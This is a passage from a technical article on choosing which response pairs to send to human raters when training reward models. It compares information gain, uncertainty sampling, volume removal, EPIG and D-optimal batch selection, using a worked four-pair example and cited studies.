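The answers to pairs 1 and 3 are about equally hard to predict, but pair 3 is worth nearly 200 times as much. Knowing θ would make its answer much easier to predict, but would hardly help with pair 1.

Pair 4 comes first here, although no classical criterion gave it any labels. At θ = (1, 0), the more helpful response is almost certain to win, so seeing it win would tell us little. But the prior puts a standard deviation of 1 around that guess, which leaves a 16% chance that the helpfulness weight is negative and raters prefer the less helpful response. A label on pair 4 tests that possibility with almost no noise.

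A designer who finds the possibility absurd should change the prior. If the prior standard deviation of the helpfulness weight is 0.3, the gain from pair 4 drops to about 0.02 bits. The ranking of extreme pairs therefore depends on the tails of the prior, which people rarely think about when they set a variance to 1 for convenience.

Most of the error in the last column comes from relying on one value of θ. If the designer instead averages the determinant formula over many values drawn from the prior, the four pairs score 0.002, 0.248, 0.327 and 0.383, in the same order as the true gains.

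### Uncertainty sampling and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling, the most common substitute, keeps H(y) and drops the second term. The designer chooses the comparisons whose predicted win rates are closest to 50%. Statisticians call this maximum entropy sampling, and Houlsby and colleagues trace it to regression problems in which every measurement has the same noise. In those problems the second term is the same for every candidate, so dropping it does not affect which one is chosen. Dropping it is also harmless when θ completely determines the answer, because the term is then zero.

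Neither condition holds under Bradley–Terry, where the noise is greatest for near ties. Uncertainty sampling ranks the four pairs 3, 1, 2, 4. The worst pair comes second and the best comes last. (Volume removal, a criterion from robotics, has a similar weakness.)

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against eight alternatives on classification datasets and on three sets of comparisons that they built from regression data. In the classification experiments, every alternative needed more labels than BALD on average to come close to the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool. But uncertainty sampling did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. It may therefore not match BALD when annotators agree with one another only moderately.

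Ensemble disagreement keeps both terms but approximates the posterior with less computation. The developer trains several reward models, perhaps from different random starting points, and treats them as draws from the posterior. The entropy of their average win rate, minus the average of their entropies, then estimates the gain. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the models differ from one another as much as real draws from the posterior would.

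Developers often simplify further, and the simplifications behave differently. Suppose the ensemble really did match the prior in the example.

| Measure of disagreement | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predicted win rate | 0.0006 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Variance of the predicted gap | 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Split of votes for the two responses | 84/16 | 84/16 | 50/50 | 84/16 |

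The variance of the win rate ranks the pairs in the same order as the true gain, although it barely separates pairs 3 and 4. The variance of the gap ignores the noise in the answer, so it can't distinguish pair 2 from pair 3, and it keeps growing as the responses move further apart. Votes do worst because they ignore how confident each model is, a criticism Houlsby and colleagues make of query by committee, the method that selects the most evenly split vote. A model's vote on pairs 1, 2 and 4 depends only on whether its helpfulness weight is positive, so all three pairs produce the same split and a near-duplicate looks as useful as the best pair in the pool.

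### Information about something else

The gain so far counts information about all of θ, some of which may not matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that can represent any smooth curve. Someone wants to predict the curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, there are more measurements, and they are farther from that interval. The information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to nothing.

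They also found that BALD became less accurate as the pool it chose from grew. Larger pools contain more unusual examples, and an unusual example can be very informative about parameters that don't affect ordinary ones.

Their alternative is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The designer supplies a set of target comparisons, and each candidate comparison is scored by how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the answer to a target, averaged over the targets. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's work in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies EPIG to models of tabular data, notes that the score is zero exactly when no answer to the candidate would change the prediction for any target.

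Suppose every target has the same feature difference as pair 2, so only helpfulness matters. Pair 4 then scores 0.138 bits, pair 2 scores 0.081 and pair 1 scores 0.0005. Pair 3 scores zero because the prior treats the two weights as independent, so an answer about length gives no information about helpfulness. The scores are all lower than the gains about θ because the target's answer is noisy, so even perfect knowledge of θ would not predict it with certainty.

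EPIG resembles V-optimality. When answers are numerical and errors are normal, the variance of a prediction doesn't depend on the rater's answer, and *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses this fact to simplify the EPIG formula. In this case, EPIG lowers the average logarithm of the predictive variances, while V-optimality lowers the average of the variances themselves. The logarithm keeps a single comparison with high predictive variance from dominating the design.

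The targets need no labels, and raters never have to see them. A developer could take the targets from private user conversations and still draw the candidates from material raters are allowed to read. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention privacy as one reason for separating the two.

They also concede that parameters and predictions are tightly linked in linear models, so reducing uncertainty about one usually reduces uncertainty about the other. A reward model with fixed features is linear in θ, so it can't produce a case as extreme as the curve example. But with 4,096 weights and a limited budget, a developer can still spend many labels on directions that hardly vary among the responses of interest.

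The knowledge gradient is again based on expected utility and measures how much an answer would improve the next decision. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) defines it, for someone searching for the best item in a set, as the expected rise, after one more answer, in the highest posterior mean reward of any item.

Suppose the developer must choose between two equally long responses, one of which is one unit more helpful. Its expected advantage is 1, so the developer would choose it today.

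- Pair 3 has a value of zero, because length is irrelevant to this choice.
- Pair 4 has a 17% chance of an upset, in which the less helpful response wins. The expected helpfulness weight would then fall to −0.43 and the developer would switch. On average the answer is worth 0.07 units of reward.
- Pair 2 has a 22% chance of an upset, which would lower the expected weight to exactly 0. The developer would have no reason to switch, so the knowledge gradient is zero even though the answer carries a quarter of a bit.

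Two upsets in a row on pair 2 would lower the expected weight to −0.41 and reverse the choice. The knowledge gradient does not include this possibility because it covers only the next answer.

Until recently, the knowledge gradient was also awkward to calculate, because the posterior after a comparison isn't normal. Earlier work replaced it with the expected reward of the better response in the pair, but maximising that substitute is equivalent to maximising the knowledge gradient only when raters make no errors. Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the posterior mean after a comparison, assuming that the posterior beforehand is normal and that the rater's choice follows a probit curve, which is very similar in shape to the logistic.

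### Aiming at a treatment effect

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) takes the choice of target further. It asks which of two Parkinson's disease drugs is better for a given patient when the drugs affect 13 symptoms in different ways. Clinicians compare pairs of symptom profiles, and a Bradley–Terry-style model with a probit curve estimates how they weigh one symptom against another. The target is the probability that a patient's outcome on one drug would be preferable to a similar patient's outcome on the other.

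Their criterion is the information a clinician's answer gives about this probability, averaged over the patients who will need treatment. To make the criterion computable, they approximate the probability by a weighted sum of reward gaps, with the most weight on pairs of outcomes that are hardest for the model to rank. The target is then a linear function of the rewards, so the method is roughly c-optimality adapted to yes-or-no answers. A question whose answer is very uncertain can still score zero if that answer is uncorrelated with the target.

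They tested it on 2,000 partly synthetic patients, with 1.37 million candidate comparisons and a simulated clinician. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 runs.

| Difference between the drugs | Random choice | BALD | EPIG | Targeted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
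| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

All the methods used the same model of the clinician, and EPIG had the same target patients as the new criterion, so the differences come from what each criterion is designed to learn. BALD gained little over random choice in the lower two rows and nothing at 40 comparisons. It selects comparisons that are informative about the clinician's preferences in general, including trade-offs that don't arise between the two drugs.

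The advantage is largest when labels are scarce. By 150 comparisons, EPIG's error was almost as low, at 0.4 against 0.3 in the mild case. The simulated clinician also followed a single fixed rule, without the disagreement found among real clinicians. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for kinds of patient who are rare among the targets, a risk for any targeted criterion.

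### Choosing one pair at a time

A budget buys thousands of comparisons, so designers cannot search every possible set of them. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, note that finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Designers therefore choose greedily, starting with the pair that has the largest gain and then repeatedly taking the pair that adds most to those already chosen, until the budget runs out.

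In the example, the first choice is pair 4, which adds 0.465 bits. Pair 3 would then add its full 0.333 bits, since it concerns a different weight. A second answer to pair 4 would add only 0.176 bits, and pair 2 would add only 0.117, less than half of what it would add if asked first. After pair 3, the best choice is a second answer to pair 3, which would add 0.218 bits.

A designer who scored each pair only once would miss these changes and fill the batch with near-copies. Some approximations have the same flaw, but it is harder to notice. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that replacing the log-determinant with a trace makes a batch's score the sum of its members' scores. In the example, a designer using the trace at θ = (1, 0) would choose pair 3 every time.

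Greedy choice works reasonably well because the gain is submodular, meaning that a new pair never adds more to a large set of pairs than it would to a smaller set inside it. The gain from a new pair is the entropy of its answer given the earlier answers, minus the entropy that would remain if θ were known. On average, earlier answers can only lower the first entropy, and they don't change the second because raters' answers are independent given θ.

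That property guarantees that n pairs chosen greedily have at least 63% of the gain of the best possible set of n pairs. At any stage, adding the whole best set to the current one would close the remaining shortfall from the best set's gain, so at least one of its pairs must close at least 1/n of that shortfall. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after n choices the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the best set's gain, which is less than 37%. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that choosing 3n questions greedily guarantees at least 95% of the gain of the best n. The paper assumes a finite pool of questions and no sampling error in the gains.

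The argument compares the greedy set with the best set fixed in advance. A designer who sees each answer before choosing the next pair could do better than any fixed set. Rainforth and colleagues explain that greedy choice can fall short in this setting because it ignores how the current question affects what can be learned from later ones. One remedy is to train a neural network beforehand, on simulated experiments, to take later questions into account when choosing each one. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have outperformed greedy choice but had not yet been scaled up to large problems.

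The guarantee also applies only to information about θ as a whole. Suppose the target is the helpfulness weight, and raters give numerical scores with an error variance of 1. A pair that differs only in length, by 2 units, gives no information about helpfulness by itself. But if a rater has already scored a pair in which one response is 2 units longer and 2 units more helpful, that score might reflect either feature. The length-only pair then helps to separate them, adding 0.42 bits about helpfulness. Because the earlier score makes this pair more informative, returns are not diminishing and the 63% guarantee no longer holds. EPIG and the treatment-effect criterion can both have this problem, and so can the knowledge gradient, as the two upsets on pair 2 showed.

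## When near ties teach little

Pair 1 is almost worthless, but uncertainty sampling ranks it second of the four because it treats all near ties alike. Pair 1 is a near-duplicate pair, whose two responses hardly differ in any feature. Pair 3 is the simplest kind of trade-off pair, whose responses differ greatly although the designer predicts a tie. More often, each response in a trade-off pair has a different advantage, and the designer expects the advantages to cancel. For example, one answer may be thorough but rambling, while the other is short but leaves something out.

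### What the predicted win rate hides

Write p for the win rate at a particular θ, and p̄ for its average over all the values of θ that the designer considers plausible. The variance of the rater's answer splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The average of p(1 − p) is the rater's inconsistency. The designer can learn only from the other part, the variance of p, which is one of the measures of ensemble disagreement described earlier. Under the same prior, the four pairs split as follows.

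| Pair | Total, p̄(1 − p̄) | Rater's inconsistency | Disagreement about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.151 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

A criterion calculated from p̄ alone depends only on the total, which is almost the same for pairs 1 and 3. To tell them apart, the designer needs either the feature difference x or the win rates at several values of θ. One reward model's scores give only one win rate per pair, so a developer with only those scores can't distinguish a near-duplicate from a trade-off.

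### Volume removal

Volume removal is a criterion from robotics, where people compare two robot motions instead of two texts. If people never make mistakes, each answer rules out every θ that would have produced the opposite answer, and the best question cuts the remaining region in half. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore looks for the question that removes the most volume when the person gives whichever answer removes less.

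Real people do make mistakes, so an answer can't rule out a θ completely. The method instead multiplies the prior density at each θ by the probability of the answer at that θ, and does not rescale the result. The density used to add up to 1 and now adds up to less. The shortfall is the volume removed, and its average over the possible answers is

1 − Σ (mean P)²,

where mean P is the probability of an answer averaged over θ, and the sum runs over the answers. With two answers this equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), twice the total in the table, so volume removal ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does. The worst-case version gives the same choice, as Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, shows for questions with two options.

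In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score on this criterion. With K options, the mean probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/K. Identical options meet this condition, so they reach the maximum of 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for a pair. With two identical options, either answer halves the density at every θ, which removes half the volume but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume, and the designer would learn nothing from them.

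They also describe two questions that volume removal scores equally. In one, every plausible θ gives even odds. In the other, half the plausible values of θ make the first option almost certain to win and the other half make the second option almost certain to win. The mean probabilities are 50% in both cases, although one answer carries no information and the other carries nearly a full bit. (The printed proof of the theorem uses the average of the squares instead of the square of the average. The theorem survives that change, but the equal scores in this example do not.)

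Part of the method's appeal was a proof that choosing questions greedily removes nearly as much volume as the best adaptive sequence would. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this is the volume of the distribution before rescaling, so the guarantee implies little about learning.

Earlier studies had still found that volume removal worked in practice. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, this is because the space of robot motions is hard to search, so the software often stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one. A developer with a finite pool of comparisons can't rely on this, because they can score every pair, and the search will then find any near-duplicates in the pool.

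The paper's example is a robot that has to learn how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's ideal. Volume removal may lead it to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would split the range in half if people could tell the two speeds apart, but a choice between 2 and 8 would split it at the same midpoint. If the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal, someone whose ideal is 7 would choose 8 over 2 about 98% of the time, but 5.1 over 4.9 only about 55%.

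### Trials with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with expected information gain on four simulated tasks: controlling a linear dynamical system, driving near another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They drew 100 reward vectors at random, simulated noisy answers for each, and used each criterion to choose from 500,000 randomly generated questions. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true θ and draws from the posterior.

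Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random questions. A wrong answer favours the option with the lower true reward. The reduction was clearest among the early questions. The result did not change when the software searched continuously on three of the tasks instead of choosing from a fixed set.

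They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 to work with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. In all three settings, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. Volume removal produced several questions whose options people couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two simulations, participants watched two motions, each optimised for the reward one method had learned, and on average they preferred the one based on information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the physical robot because computing its best motion would have taken too long.

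The study gives good evidence against near-duplicates, but it didn't test random questions, so it doesn't show how much real people gain from careful selection. The researchers also had participants rank the features by importance beforehand to make their answers consistent. Raters of language-model responses may be less consistent.

### An "about equal" answer

A rater who can't separate two options could be allowed to reply that they are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person notices:

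P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap)),

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap)),

with the remaining probability going to "about equal". At δ = 1, the value in their simulations, a person facing an exact tie says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If the gap is 2, the shares are 22% for "about equal", 73% for the better option and 5% for the worse one.

With the third answer, identical options are no longer the optimum. The maximum volume removed is now 0.667, which requires all three answers to be equally likely on average, and the 46/27/27 split gives only 0.642. In the four-pair example, the trade-off pair (pair 3) would score 0.664, above the near-duplicate (pair 1) at 0.641. But pair 2 would score only 0.51, so volume removal would still choose the near-duplicate over a pair whose answer is worth more than a hundred times as much. This is consistent with the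 simulations, in which the extra answer helped volume removal but information gain performed better with or without it.

The "about equal" option is also useful when pairs are chosen by information gain. It reduced wrong answers, and the "about equal" replies were themselves informative. When the researchers discarded those replies, learning slowed on three of the four tasks and hardly changed on the fourth. The designer learns from an "about equal" reply that the advantages in a trade-off pair cancel, but learns nothing new if the pair is a near-duplicate. At an exact tie with δ = 1, the option raises the factor that multiplies xxᵀ in the information from 0.25 to 0.29, a small improvement that still leaves little information in a pair whose x is close to zero. The option also helped in a further simulation where δ varied between people and was unknown, so the designer doesn't need to know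 each person's threshold.

### The most informative gap

A designer who wants to measure a preference whose direction is already known should not aim for even odds. Suppose the designer can make two responses more or less different along a fixed direction u, so that x = tu for some size t. The gap is then t(u·θ), and the information about that direction is p(1 − p)t², which is proportional to

gap² · p(1 − p).

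As the gap grows, gap² rises and p(1 − p) falls. To find the balance:

- Write p(1 − p) as 1 / (4 cosh²(gap/2)).
- Take the logarithm of the product, which is 2 log(gap) − 2 log cosh(gap/2) plus a constant.
- Set its derivative, 2/gap − tanh(gap/2), to zero.

The best gap therefore satisfies

gap · tanh(gap/2) = 2,

which gives a gap of 2.40 and a win rate of 92%.

| Gap | Win rate of better response | Information, as a share of the maximum |
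|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

Information is highest at a win rate of about 92%, but any rate from 75% to almost 99% gives at least half the maximum, so the designer doesn't have to hit 92% exactly. Near 50% the information falls toward zero, because responses can tie along a direction that raters care about only if they are alike in that direction.

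If u·θ is zero, the gap stays at zero however far apart the responses are, so p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 and the information grows with t² without limit. Suppose the features are helpfulness and brevity, each with a weight of 1. The best pair in which one response is better on both has x = (1.2, 1.2) and gives 0.22 units of information along its own direction. A trade-off pair of the same size, x = (1.2, −1.2), gives 0.72. Doubling x would quadruple the trade-off pair's information but reduce the other pair's.

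The two pairs also measure different things. When one response is better in every way, the answer helps to show how strong raters' preferences are overall. The answer to a trade-off pair shows how much brevity raters would give up for more helpfulness. That rate determines which response they prefer whenever neither is both briefer and more helpful. Alignment, the measure used in the robot simulations, does not depend on the overall strength of preferences, so only learning how the weights compare with one another improves it.

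### Why close matches suit tournaments

The advice to compare evenly matched items is right for a league table, where each competitor has a separate score independent of any features. The vector x has a 1 for one competitor, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, so its length is the same for every match. Only p(1 − p) varies, and it is largest at even odds. Under this model, two copies of the same essay would be separate competitors, and comparing them would count as just as informative as any other close match.

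Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested selection methods for this setting, with teachers' comparisons of pupils' work in mind. They simulated 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five levels of judging noise, running each combination 50 times. Entropy selection, another name for uncertainty sampling, recovered the true ranking best at every noise level except the highest.

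At the highest noise level, a version of the knowledge gradient ordered the items more accurately than entropy selection. It chooses the comparison expected to do most to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, it put 7% of item pairs in the wrong order in the median run, compared with 9% for entropy selection. At half the noise, both put 4% in the wrong order. Even at the highest noise level, entropy selection was better at estimating how uncertain each item's rank was.

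The highest noise level is not extreme for language-model data. The items' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, and the noise in judging each item had a standard deviation of 10. Two judges who independently compared a random pair would agree with a kappa of roughly 0.49, close to the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found among their annotators. At half the noise, which Jayasinghe and colleagues consider closer to real judging, kappa would be about 0.71.

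They suggest that entropy selection performs poorly at high noise because it selects pairs that look uncertain only because the answers are unreliable. Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They replaced some of the answers with coin tosses and recorded how many they could replace before each method put more than 10% of item pairs in the wrong order. At the highest noise level, entropy selection stayed within that limit with up to 20% of answers replaced, while the knowledge gradient did so only when every answer was genuine. So which method is more robust may depend on the kind of noise.

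### The dispute over utility balance

Market researchers have argued about near ties, which they call utility balance: offering people products they should find about equally attractive. Huber and Zwerina argued for it in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* (1996). Researchers at the time usually designed choice experiments as if people gave every product feature zero weight. Huber and Zwerina instead used reasonable guesses at the weights to match the options in each question more evenly. In five experimental designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong.

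They traded utility balance off against three other aims: varying the features independently, showing each level of a feature equally often, and avoiding options that share the same levels. The last aim rules out near-duplicates, so the remaining questions are mostly trade-offs. Kessels' design, which used near ties chosen only because their answers were unpredictable, had a D-efficiency of just 38%. These findings are consistent because utility balance helps only if the options differ widely in their features.

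Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, criticized the practice of choosing near ties in a different kind of survey. They studied widely used commercial software that shows people two products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other on a numerical scale. After each answer, the software looks for a new pair that its current estimates rate as nearly equal. They found that choosing pairs this way makes the estimated weights too large, and that the smallest weights have the largest proportional error.

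A two-feature example shows how the bias arises. Suppose a buyer values a handle at 3 and a pocket at 2, and gives ratings with a standard error of 2. The first question compares the handle with the pocket, and the answer averages 1. If the answer is positive, the pocket looks less valuable, so the next question is about the pocket alone because that is closest to balanced. The researcher then estimates the handle's value by adding the first answer to the pocket's value. This happens only when the first answer is positive, and positive answers average 2.0 instead of 1, so the handle's estimate is too high. A negative first answer inflates the pocket's value in the same way. Averaged over many buyers, both estimates are 0.7 too high, which is 23% for the handle and 35% for the pocket.

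Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse because the pair that looks most balanced is likely to be one whose imbalance the researcher has underestimated. In their simulation of 1,000 respondents, the smallest of ten weights came out 18% too high and the largest 12% too high. The bias disappeared when they drew fresh errors for the earlier answers, which broke the link between those errors and the choice of question. In a real survey about laptop bags, the average weight was 42% larger for the 80 people who answered balanced questions than for the 88 who answered a fixed set. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the difference may come from chance or from how people use the rating scale.

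Much of the dispute depends on whether raters choose between two responses or rate the gap between them. When they rate the gap with constant error variance, the information contains no p(1 − p) factor, so a tie is not more informative in itself, and requiring ties only shrinks the set of pairs the designer can use. When raters only choose, the factor is present and is largest at even odds. Hauser and Toubia themselves suggest switching to choice questions. A developer who asks raters how much better one response is, and analyses the replies as numbers, therefore has little reason to seek near ties.

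### Whether raters can answer trade-off pairs

For yes-or-no comparisons, the theory strongly favours trade-off pairs. They combine the largest p(1 − p) with a large x, and their answers settle the exchange rates between features. They need not be difficult for the rater, because a pair can look like a tie to the designer simply because the rater's weights are unknown. Under the prior in the example, the length weight could easily be 1 or −1, and a rater with either weight would pick their preferred side of pair 3 about 88% of the time. Averaged over the prior, the rater would choose the response with the higher true reward 78% of the time.

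That advantage fades as the designer learns. If raters are indifferent to length, about 24 answers to pair 3 would reduce the standard deviation of the length weight from 1 to 0.2. The average chance of picking the response with the higher reward would then be only 58%. Pair 3 was useful at first for learning the rater's taste, but by then the designer would have learned that the rater has almost no preference between its two responses. This may help explain why information gain reduced wrong answers most clearly among the early questions in the robot simulations.

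The more serious objection is that raters may be less reliable on trade-offs than Bradley–Terry assumes. In the model, the chance of an error depends only on the gap in reward between the two responses. Choices should therefore be equally noisy whether the responses are equally good on every feature or have large advantages that cancel, and a small change in reward should affect both kinds of choice equally. But weighing thoroughness against brevity takes more thought than noticing that one answer is better in every way. A tired rater might choose at random or consider only one of the two features.

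Unreliable raters could make a clear win more useful than a trade-off, but they could hardly make a near-duplicate worth labelling. If raters choose at random on some share of trade-off pairs and follow the model on the rest, the information in a tie is multiplied by (1 − share)². Pair 3, the trade-off, gives 1.0 unit per label and pair 2, the clear win, gives 0.42, so pair 3 becomes less informative than pair 2 once the share exceeds about 35%. The share would have to reach 95% to bring pair 3 down to the level of the near-duplicate. Random choices that the designer doesn't know about also pull the estimated weight towards zero, and more labels won't correct that.

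Direct evidence on raters' errors is scarce. In one dataset, Hauser and Toubia found that people's errors were at least as large on balanced questions as on fixed ones, contrary to the popular belief that challenging questions elicit better answers. But their respondents were giving ratings, and the study doesn't separate trade-offs from near-duplicates. *Asking Easy Questions* reports that participants found information-gain questions easier than volume-removal ones, but it doesn't compare trade-offs with clear wins. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, entropy selection has done worse than random choice, and some developers deliberately choose pairs with large gaps in quality.

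Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person answering. To make questions simpler, they suggest subtracting a penalty from the information gain, with a larger penalty when several features differ by similar amounts. This would barely affect Pair 3, whose answers differ only in length. The designer would be less likely to choose the pair with the thorough but rambling answer and the short one, although comparing them directly is the quickest way to learn how raters weigh thoroughness against brevity.

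## Applying the criteria to language-model reward models

The four-pair example needs only a 2-by-2 information matrix. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, more than any computer can store. Designers therefore treat every layer except the last as frozen while they choose pairs, so the example's formulas still apply. With 4,096 features, the matrix has 17 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory.

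Shen and colleagues train a small network on a fixed embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and its response. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units each, so its last layer has only 64 weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep all 3,072 features from Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models.

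The drawback is that a last-layer design can only account for differences the network already represents. If the network gives a sarcastic answer and a sincere one almost the same features, the design will treat them as near-duplicates, even though raters would see the difference and their answers could train the lower layers to represent it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good embeddings, but they retrain every layer of the small network after each batch, so the features can improve.

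Liu and colleagues suggest including the lower layers by replacing x with the gradient of the predicted gap with respect to every trainable parameter. For the last layer alone, this gradient is x, so the formula is the same but the vector is longer. This makes the matrix too large again, so they propose approximations that keep only its diagonal or a few blocks. Lin et al. (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, also allow for non-linear rewards and use the language model itself as the reward model that guides selection.

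### One round of selection

A last-layer D-optimal design runs in rounds.

1. Run every prompt and response in the pool through the network, store the features, and subtract to get x for each pair.
2. Fit θ by logistic regression to the labels collected so far. The first round has none, so start with a random or deliberately varied batch.
3. Compute each pair's predicted win rate p and the factor p(1 − p).
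4. Select the batch that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, counting earlier labels and a small prior precision.
5. Send the batch to raters.
6. Refit and return to step 3, or to step 1 if the lower layers have changed.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 500 pairs from 20,000. Greedy selection avoids that search and relies on an identity called the matrix determinant lemma:

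det(M + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) = det(M) · (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x).

A designer who has M⁻¹ can therefore score a pair without computing a new determinant. With 4,096 features, each score takes about 17 million multiplications instead of tens of billions.

After each choice the designer has to update M⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which the Stanford course also teaches, does this without inverting the matrix again. Statisticians call it a rank-one update, because xxᵀ adds information in only one direction. For any other pair z in the pool, the update lowers zᵀM⁻¹z by

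p(1 − p)(zᵀM⁻¹x)² / (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x).

Adding x to the batch lowers the score of a copy of x the most and leaves the score of an unrelated pair unchanged. With a prior precision of 1 for each weight, pair 3 starts with a score of 1.0. Once it is in the batch, a second copy scores only 0.5, close to pair 2's 0.42.

Without these updates, a batch fills with near copies. Suppose the pool contains a hundred copies each of pairs 2 and 3, and the designer takes the hundred pairs with the highest starting scores. All of them will be copies of pair 3, and the designer will learn nothing about helpfulness. Greedy selection with updates would split the batch about evenly between the two pairs and reach a determinant 11 times as large.

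Liu and colleagues skip the updates within a batch to save time. In a simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, taking the top 100 pairs at once cut the running time from 1,001 seconds to 18. The determinant of the estimates' covariance rose from 5.6 to 9.4 (in units of 10⁻¹¹), an increase that about 11% more labels would offset. The loss was probably small because each new batch could correct the imbalance left by the previous one. A developer who can collect only one or two batches cannot make these repeated corrections.

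### Frank–Wolfe

A designer can adjust each comparison's share of the budget directly instead of building a list of pairs, using an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. At each step, the method approximates the criterion with a linear function at the current design. Putting the whole budget on one comparison optimises that function, so the method moves part of the budget to that comparison and repeats.

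For D-optimality, that comparison is the one with the largest weighted variance d = p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x, the quantity in the equivalence theorem. With k weights, the best share of the budget to move is

(d − k) / (k(d − 1)),

which comes from maximising the determinant along the line between the two designs. The table starts from an even split over the four pairs.

| Step | Largest weighted variance | Budget moved | Shares of pairs 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | D-efficiency |
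|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 55% |
| 1 | Pair 3, 4.00 | 33% | 17 / 17 / 50 / 17 | 64% |
| 2 | Pair 2, 4.93 | 37% | 10 / 48 / 31 / 10 | 79% |
| 3 | Pair 3, 3.19 | 27% | 8 / 35 / 50 / 8 | 85% |

The method stops when the largest value is close to k, which is 2 here. Each step shrinks the shares of pairs 1 and 4, but never to zero.

Frank–Wolfe suits a developer who wants to choose all the comparisons in advance. It gives each comparison a share of the labels, which the developer must convert to a whole number. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* that rounding every share up adds at most k(k + 1)/2 labels, where k is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that limit is about 8.4 million labels, so the guarantee means little for a large reward model.

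Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They score each pair by how fast the determinant for the whole pool would fall if that pair counted for slightly less, then take the pairs with the highest scores. The score is p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x, with M computed from the whole pool. In the four-pair pool, pair 3 scores 1.0 and pair 2 scores 0.82, so the method picks the right pairs for a batch of two.

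The approximation can fail when the pool contains many copies of a good pair. With ten copies of pair 3, each copy scores only 0.1, because the other nine cover its direction. Pair 4 scores 0.17, so the batch becomes pairs 2 and 4, neither of which gives information about length. Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores. In this pool, that would give the copies of pair 3 half the labels on average.

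### Shen and colleagues' experiments

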